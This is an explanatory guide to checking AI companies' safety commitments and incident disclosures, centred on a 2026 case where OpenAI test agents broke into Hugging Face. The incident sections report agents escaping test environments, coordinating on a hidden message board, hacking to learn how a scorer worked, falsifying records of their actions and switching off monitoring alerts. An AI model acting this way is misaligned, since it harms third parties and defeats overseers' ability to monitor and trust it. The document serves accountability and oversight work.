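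Readers need little skill to check for silent edits. They can save the page on the day of the promise, save it again every month and whenever the company releases a major model, and compare the versions with a free tool. Free services can also email them when a page changes. PDFs need extra care, because a company can replace the file without changing its address or cover date. The Midas Project's public tracker, Watchtower, records changes to AI companies' safety policies and what the group considers violations of them. It is a good place to start, but the group campaigns for stricter rules, so it is best to compare the original documents before repeating its conclusions.

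Most edits are harmless. The ones worth checking are a "must" that has become a "may", a number or deadline that has disappeared, and a new condition on an existing duty. A reader who finds one can ask the company when it made the change and why. SB 53's rule on justifying changes covers safety frameworks, but not blog posts or web pages of commitments.

News reports can also change after publication. *Fortune* rewrote the headline of its February 2026 story on the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute to make clear that OpenAI denied the allegation, and moved the denial higher up. It explained both changes in a dated note at the end of the story. AI companies could do the same when they edit their promises.

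### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold.

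The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without misalignment safeguards that a High rating required. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

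OpenAI had raised the issue itself in a note in the system card, writing that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed these safeguards before internal use. It said it had intended to require them only when the High rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had this ability.

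The claim is easier to judge in parts:

| Question | Public evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat the model as High for cybersecurity? | The system card | Yes |
| Did that rating alone require misalignment safeguards? | The framework in force when OpenAI released the model | Disputed |
| Could the model work independently for long periods? | Indirect tests and the judgement of OpenAI's own experts | Not established |
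| Were adequate safeguards in place? | OpenAI's description of its monitoring | Apparently not in full |
| Did California act on the claim? | A statement from the attorney general's office in February 2026 | The office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation |

The Midas Project has the better argument about the wording. Outsiders can rely only on what a company wrote, and OpenAI published its explanation with the model instead of correcting the framework beforehand. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI safety, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed. All three are frequent critics of the industry, and a court might be more willing to consider what OpenAI meant. But there is little reason to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, because it chose the words.

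Even on OpenAI's reading, the defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which nobody has established. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust test or threshold for such autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The card also reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This isn't proof of autonomy, because government experts were directing the work and the card doesn't explain how much they helped, but it gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's confidence.

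OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but not in real time. It conceded that this monitoring would not prevent harm in the way its framework's standard for internal deployment would require.

A fair report would say that OpenAI released the model without safeguards that its framework appears to require, and that OpenAI disputes this reading. It would not say that OpenAI broke the law. A prosecutor's refusal to comment isn't evidence either way, so anyone returning to the story can check court records and the attorney general's announcements for a complaint, settlement or penalty. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI is about the later attack on Hugging Face.

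*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that the attack had revived the argument. The models involved had reportedly operated on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. His question is a good one, but it concerns different models, whose autonomy in July can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

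The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way to reach that level involves finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer *Fortune*'s specific questions about the rating.

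In August OpenAI warned that a later model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity, and paused some internal work on it until stronger controls were in place, which is less than halting development. To judge whether OpenAI kept the promise, an outsider would need to know what stopped, what continued and when the new safeguards were ready.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause if a model reached a certain level of capability before the matching safeguards were in place. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

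Gallagher quotes the reasons given by two of the company's senior figures. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic could not make commitments by itself while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

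Karnofsky's reason deserves to be taken seriously. If crossing a threshold means stopping work, the people testing the model have a motive to conclude that it falls below the threshold. Removing the requirement to stop could make their assessments more honest. Readers can look for signs of this in later system cards, such as Anthropic acknowledging dangerous capabilities sooner and with less hedging.

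Kaplan's reason helps explain why a company acting alone might not keep a pledge to pause, but it is a weaker excuse for withdrawing one. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and such a pledge matters most when pausing would hurt the company. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

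The right finding for this pledge is "changed". To show that Anthropic had also broken the old pledge, a critic would need evidence that a model passed a threshold while the pledge was in force and that the company continued without the safeguards. The change was probably lawful. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which, according to Gallagher, defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

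### Promises by governments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft that month, but Gallagher describes it as mostly placeholders. The company published a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline.

That version contained a rule that outsiders could test: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. If the published rule made no exception for coding models, the release broke it.

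In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work on defining when the risks of frontier AI would be severe, with proposals to follow before the Paris summit. The closing statement in Paris set no such thresholds, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it. Officials may have continued the work in private, so we can conclude only that there is no public evidence that governments agreed on thresholds by the ministers' deadline.

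In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto also promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, said more cautiously that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Nobody announced that the promise had changed, but the new wording allows the government to work on a law for years without introducing one.

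This promise is easy to check, because Parliament's website lists every bill. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy included no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for wide-ranging legislation. The government had not delivered the law after more than two years, but it still had time before the next general election.

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

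A reporter can track three commitments by six companies in a table with 18 boxes. For each company, the reporter asks whether it has named its auditor, whether its board has set up the committee and who sits on it, and whether the company can point to any control it introduced after signing. The reporter can ask again in six months and compare the answers.

The president also promised to name somebody to oversee the accord. In early October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", which seems to meet that promise. Showing that Clayton is overseeing the accord would take more, such as a published list of what each company has done. The 2023 commitments had no such list, so researchers had to compile one themselves.

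### What followed the executives' calls for regulation

The heads of AI companies have been asking governments to regulate AI for years. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. He and others called for regulation again in 2026. A call for regulation isn't quite a promise, but it implies that the company will support a suitable bill and take whatever steps it can without one.

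OpenAI changed its position the most. It had argued in *AI progress and recommendations* that AI at roughly the level of the time should face minimal extra regulation, and it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the same law. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI controls, warned that the cost of new rules could protect established developers from smaller rivals. OpenAI had made much the same point in 2025, when it argued against state rules. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be needed, and a company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong.

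Anthropic's position changed less. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already calling for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, after the Hugging Face attack, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company, as Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* reports.

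The industry was divided. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported deliberate pacing but did not want a few companies to control the oversight. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for federal law. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed within hours with an essay of their own. By early December the record looked like this:

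| Who asked, and for what | What the company has done itself | What legislators have done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: California should require monitoring of models during training and testing | Tightened controls on its research systems and temporarily paused its largest planned training run of one kind | The state's review has recommended stricter rules, which need legislation |
| Amodei, September: slow down so that safety work can keep up | Delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | Some members of Congress want to go further and ban superintelligence |
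| Amodei, 30 November: make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor | Announced the training delay, which is a different measure | Too early to judge |
| Amodei, 30 November: let the government halt development of dangerous models | Only a government can do this | Too early to judge |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November: limit how far superintelligence exceeds people | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
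| Anthropic and OpenAI: pass three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment | Endorsed the bills | Negotiators are trying to add them to the annual defence bill |

Congress has moved fastest on the export bills. These would mainly restrict Nvidia, equipment makers and Chinese buyers, and would put little burden on Anthropic and OpenAI. Either company's support for them is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on itself.

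Amodei's delay is better evidence, but it matters what was delayed. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* first reports that Anthropic had delayed the release of a new model, but later explains that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. That stage comes months before a release, and Anthropic could make up some of the time later. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the start moved from November to January and that smaller research projects continued.

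Outsiders can't observe when pretraining starts, so they have only Anthropic's word for the delay. They also can't judge its claim that it fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, because they don't know how serious these were or how many remain. The company could make the delay easier to check by publishing the safety conditions for starting pretraining in January, and then stating whether it had met them.

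Amodei still opposes a full stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Anthropic could oppose that bill and still be consistent with what Amodei has asked for, but it would be inconsistent if it opposed a bill containing his own five principles.

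The public record will help show which bills the companies support. Quarterly federal lobbying reports list the issues and bills a company lobbied on, but they don't have to give its position. The reports for the last three months of 2026 are due in January. In California, legislative committees publish an analysis of each bill that names its registered supporters and opponents. If legislators take up the changes that OpenAI requested in August, readers can check whether OpenAI is listed as a supporter and whether it asks for amendments that would weaken those changes.

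## The 2026 agent break-ins as a test of disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An agent is a program in which a model uses software tools to work through a task with little human direction. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of their safeguards, but the agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside researchers and California's attorney general have since published accounts. Anyone can compare them to see how long each fact took to reach the public and who released it.

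### From the attack to the reports

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face. | 4 |
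| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. | 1 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish theirs. | 36 |

The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

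OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event.

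The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report says that its own alert came first and that Hugging Face helped establish the connection. In both accounts, OpenAI missed the attack while it was under way. OpenAI says it traced the attack a week after it ended, starting from an alert about something else.

Once it knew, OpenAI moved quickly, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. In its public statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report "in the coming weeks", and it kept that promise. OpenAI's report has 37 pages and the outside report has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

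Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack.

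Many of the agents had received impossible test tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. According to early accounts, they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. In November, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) still repeated Hugging Face's view that the agents were after test answers.

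### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on the day the technical report came out. The first warning sign in OpenAI's chronology came on 8 May, 64 days before the break-in, when an agent without internet access tried and failed to get out during training. By 26 May, agents had got online without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this at about that time.

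On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a second alert, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the same service. They shut it down, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again.

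OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or why it mattered that agents were communicating. But responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen agents using it a month earlier. The information had not reached the people who needed it, and an outsider could not have learned that from any safety framework or system card.

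This chronology gives considerable support to California's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. A reporter could ask who approved the 7 July restart, and whether that person knew what staff had found on 27 June.

The press reported some of the warnings before OpenAI did. On 24 July Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that an agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. Fifteen state attorneys general quoted the story in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI published its own dated account 33 days after the Reuters story.

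Before the attack, OpenAI had publicly reported agents using the internet in unintended ways. Its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* pointed to three earlier publications, including its safety page for GPT-5.6. But even a careful reader could not have known that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research systems in the week before the attack.

### How other break-ins became public

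Companies disclosed several other cases in 2026, and outsiders exposed some that companies had not disclosed. In this table, the entry on Anthropic comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the entry on OpenAI's September training run from a Press Trust of India report, and the entry on Meta from NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

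| What happened | Who told the public first | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. | The victim | 16 July, three days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. | The developer | 30 July, at least three months after the earliest of the tests |
| OpenAI's models went beyond the limits of tests that two outside partners were running. | The developer, after the partners had found the problem | 4 August |
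| OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts on a German wiki. | Outside researchers | 4 September; OpenAI acknowledged it a day later |
| An OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training. | The developer | By 25 September, within five days |
| Meta's AI systems hacked into places they should not have. | The developer | By 16 November |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. | A regulator | 16 November |

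The wiki case reflects worst on OpenAI. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) explains that the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. Much of the evidence was therefore on the open web. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had published its long report on the Hugging Face attack without disclosing the wiki incident.

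OpenAI said it had considered the episode misalignment similar to cases it had already shared. Before the summer it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be written up in research publications. The owner of a website with 17,000 unwanted posts has a practical need to know where they came from, so research publications are a fairer way to handle odd behaviour that stays inside a laboratory. OpenAI's explanation may also be incomplete. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership kept the episode quiet while it dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face incident.

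Victims can also wait a long time to learn of a break-in. In the Medicare portal case, an agent gained access on 18 June and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The comparable interval for Hugging Face was nine days, and Hugging Face had by then detected the attack itself. The two Medicare dates show how long the government was unable to respond, but a reader also needs the date of the first published account to see who informed the public.

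Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's public statement, so the publicity may have prompted Anthropic to review its past tests. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. When a company searches its old records and publishes the results, outsiders have some reason to trust its monitoring.

Google's disclosure is harder to assess. NPR names Anthropic and Meta as companies that have reported break-ins by their own systems, but does not mention Google. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. That presumably includes Google, but an industry-wide total gives no date, victim or notification to check against Google's own statements.

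Some incidents come to light during outside testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two testing partners had seen its models act outside the intended boundaries, partly because of how the partners set up the tests. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) notes that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security-testing company, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Anyone counting incidents should therefore check whether two reports describe the same event.

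### Eighty incidents admitted, 27 made public

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them to be true but does not claim first-hand knowledge, and no court has tested them.

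The state's complaint alleges that, besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to databases of widely used computer code, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies.

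The complaint has drawn the most attention for the state's claim that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

If both figures count the same kind of event over the same period, OpenAI had made public at most 34 per cent of the incidents (27 of 80) and had kept at least 53 to itself. The comparison is uncertain because the state gives the figure of 80 without defining loss of control or saying when the incidents happened. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Bonta's office also called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent could escape its test environment without attacking anybody, which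 would be a loss of control but hardly a cyber incident.

The share of incidents disclosed also depends on what counts as one incident. The July attack involved hundreds of agents over several days, and could count as one incident or many. If OpenAI mentioned a dozen escapes in one research paper, the state might have counted twelve disclosures, one or none. NPR's reporting gives some support to the general picture, since it found that the figure of 80 exceeds both what OpenAI had disclosed and what outside researchers had found. A careful reporter would write that OpenAI had reportedly disclosed about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to the state, and that nobody has published a list that would let outsiders check this.

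The state blames OpenAI for the missing list. It says the company answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. The state says that, even after issuing subpoenas, it cannot tell how large the problem is.

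OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he says the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem and will keep cooperating constructively with the attorney general. He has a point about the rest of the industry, but in the remarks that NPR and the Associated Press quote, he neither disputes nor explains the figure of 80.

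California's case draws partly on OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Other developers may conclude that candour is risky. But a company that says nothing can still face a subpoena, and a large part of the case is the allegation that OpenAI withheld information.

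The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, any profits from the alleged conduct, and an order to stop that conduct. OpenAI's records may matter more to the public than the money, because a court can order the company to hand over those it has so far refused to provide, and some of these may become public as the case proceeds.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The published accounts help to explain why California officials judged that the Hugging Face attack fell short of a critical safety incident. Most of the legal definition depends on death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The agents took data and credentials and forced two companies to rebuild systems, but none of the accounts describes anybody being hurt or damage close to $1 billion.

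The part of the definition that covers deception comes closer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions because they believed the scorer would read those records. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests meant to provoke deception may well not apply.

The definition also requires that catastrophic risk had materially increased, which is harder to show. OpenAI could argue that the agents were cheating in an exam and had no wider aim. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on another company for two and a half days without their developer noticing. Both descriptions are accurate, but the law leaves the initial judgement to the developer, which has an obvious interest in choosing the milder one.

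It is also not certain that the internal model chiefly responsible was large enough for the act to cover. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that also took part. If GPT-5.6 Sol is above the computing threshold, the internal model probably is too, although models of similar scale can take different amounts of computing to train.

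### What OpenAI, officials and critics proposed

The governor's review recommends a wider definition of reportable incidents and a 48-hour deadline for reporting them. The wider definition could have made more difference in July, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. If developers had been required to report within 48 hours when agents take control of internal systems, the state would have heard about the events of 5 July by 7 July, four days before the break-in. Under the present 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July.

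An early report would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. For the state to act, it would have needed staff who could see why a message board for agents was dangerous, and OpenAI's own responders had not recognised the danger.

Besides asking California to require monitoring, OpenAI promised on 5 September to publish a framework for reporting misalignment, saying that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard. By 16 November, Pusateri had listed creating a framework to identify such behaviour among the steps OpenAI had taken. Outsiders can judge any such framework by asking whether it would have required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, to whom, and by what date.

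In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. It had switched off protections in the tests to see what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to turn off a filter that blocks the model, but a much weaker reason to go without a monitor that only alerts staff, which need not affect the result. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

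The 15 attorneys general wanted the tests to stop until OpenAI could show that it could run them safely. They also told the company to keep 11 categories of records and to protect whistleblowers. When they wrote on 3 August, OpenAI had already disabled the test involved and stopped all work with the internal model. The attorneys general did not ask for a permanent ban, which would deprive developers of tests they use to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Their condition for resuming the tests seems reasonable.

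METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and wanted the law to require this in severe cases rather than leaving it voluntary.

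### How to read an incident report

Five questions are worth asking about almost any incident report, whether it comes from a company, a victim, a researcher or a prosecutor. The documents on the July attack show why each is useful.

1. **Who wrote it, and who could change it?** Look for a statement about payment and editing rights. Wijk and colleagues took no fee from OpenAI, although they accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for their analysis. They were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and readers can take them more seriously because of these admissions. California wrote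 its complaint to win a case, so it had no reason to include facts that help OpenAI.

2. **What period does it cover?** Compare the first date in the report with the earliest related event you know of. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read date from 7 July or later. Their report therefore cannot settle what OpenAI should have noticed in May. It also leaves out the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's report covers both.

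3. **How does the writer define an incident, and harm?** OpenAI's distinction between security incidents and misalignment helped keep the wiki episode out of public view. Definitions of harm need the same care. OpenAI writes that the attack had no impact on its customer data, which may be perfectly true, but Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of *its* customers' datasets. A useful question for any company is how many events it looked at and decided not to count.

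4. **What did the writer leave out?** OpenAI's report refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1". The outside researchers gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues handled this well. They put a statement at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. If a report has no such statement, ask for one. It also helps to write down what you expected to learn and check whether it is there, because subjects outside the agreed scope leave no black marks on the page. The outside researchers, for example, did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

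5. **Who confirmed it?** Two reports published on the same day can look as if they confirm each other. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, and OpenAI drew on their findings when writing it. Where the two agree, a reader should not assume that two teams reached the same answer independently. The match between the credentials in OpenAI's files and those in Hugging Face's records is better confirmation, because it combines evidence that the two companies held separately.

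The underlying records may also be faulty. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record on a small scale. The researchers also relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their totals of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore estimates.

Accounts also change as investigations continue. Dubach describes how both companies revised theirs. One edit replaced a firm statement about the answer key with a more cautious one. He argues that corrections aren't a sign of failure as long as the companies date them, because readers can then see what each company knew at the time. The 15 attorneys general described the attacker as a single agent when they wrote to Altman. Twenty-three days later, the outside researchers put the number at about 700. Anyone who quotes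 an early account should therefore give its date.

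## Why information is withheld and how to judge the reasons

Companies and governments usually give a reason when they withhold information about AI, and most of these reasons justify withholding something. But they often withhold a whole document for a reason that justifies removing only one paragraph. To judge a refusal, a reader has to work out what harm publication would do and whether withholding less would still prevent it.

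### Trade secrets

A company that spends billions of dollars on a training method loses part of the benefit if rivals can read how it works. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the training data, the training method and the amount of computing used. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, and said it planned to give more detail to third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

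Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold methods, but a much weaker one for withholding results. A rival can't copy anything useful from learning that a company skipped a test, logged 40 incidents or released a model against its safety team's advice. Such facts may embarrass the company, but that doesn't make them trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets also doesn't justify withholding anything the company has already told its competitors.

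Delaying disclosure can protect a secret while it still has commercial value. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer first tell regulators and auditors how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else a little later. They also suggest publishing normalised figures on computing, so that a company could, for example, report that its internal use had doubled since the last quarter without giving the total.

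### Security and misuse

Publishing some details would directly help an attacker. For example, a list of the pathogen questions that a model answered correctly could guide the people its safeguards are meant to stop. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) withholds some of its test results for this reason.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety measure. Alignment practices shape how a model behaves, for instance by training it on a set of written principles, and describing them rarely exposes a particular weakness. Safeguards such as monitors and filters catch violations, and describing these in detail can show people how to evade them. A company that cites security when it refuses to describe its alignment training therefore needs to justify the refusal more fully than one that refuses to describe its filters.

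The security argument for withholding information also weakens once the company has fixed the flaw. Software researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the software's maker, then publish it after a deadline. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. A set deadline suits AI less well, because developers may have no complete fix for a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

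When information can't be made public, a trusted body can examine it instead. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters, according to Charnock and colleagues. The testers found several ways past them, including jailbreaks that worked on many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. A company can tell the public that testers got past its filters, how long it took and whether the fix worked, without describing the method.

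### National security

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models, in which the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before its release. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The order classifies the tests of hacking ability and the threshold that brings a model into the review.

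There is a strong case for keeping the tests secret, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which attacks American agencies worry about most. The case for hiding the threshold is less clear. The order lets officials share it with developers, who are the only people able to train a model to score just below it, so hiding it from the public may do little to prevent that. Cooley also points out that the EU publishes its criteria for classifying AI by risk.

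National security becomes a poor reason for secrecy when officials use it to withhold the rules of the review as well as the tests. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the order did not classify the framework containing those rules. A White House official said that some things were unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was stating a preference and did not describe any harm that publication would cause.

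Five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would classify models as national security risks and which agencies would decide, and requested an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A reply in that form would be less secretive than withholding everything, because officials would have to separate the dangerous details from the rest.

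### Legal liability

A candid account of a failure can become evidence against the company that wrote it, as happened in California's suit against OpenAI. If staff stop writing down what went wrong, the company may stop learning from it.

Withholding information can also create legal risk. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. The company paid them $100,000, had them sign non-disclosure agreements, and told the public only a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. Fear of being sued is a poor reason to withhold information that people need to protect themselves, for example by changing a password or closing an account after a data theft.

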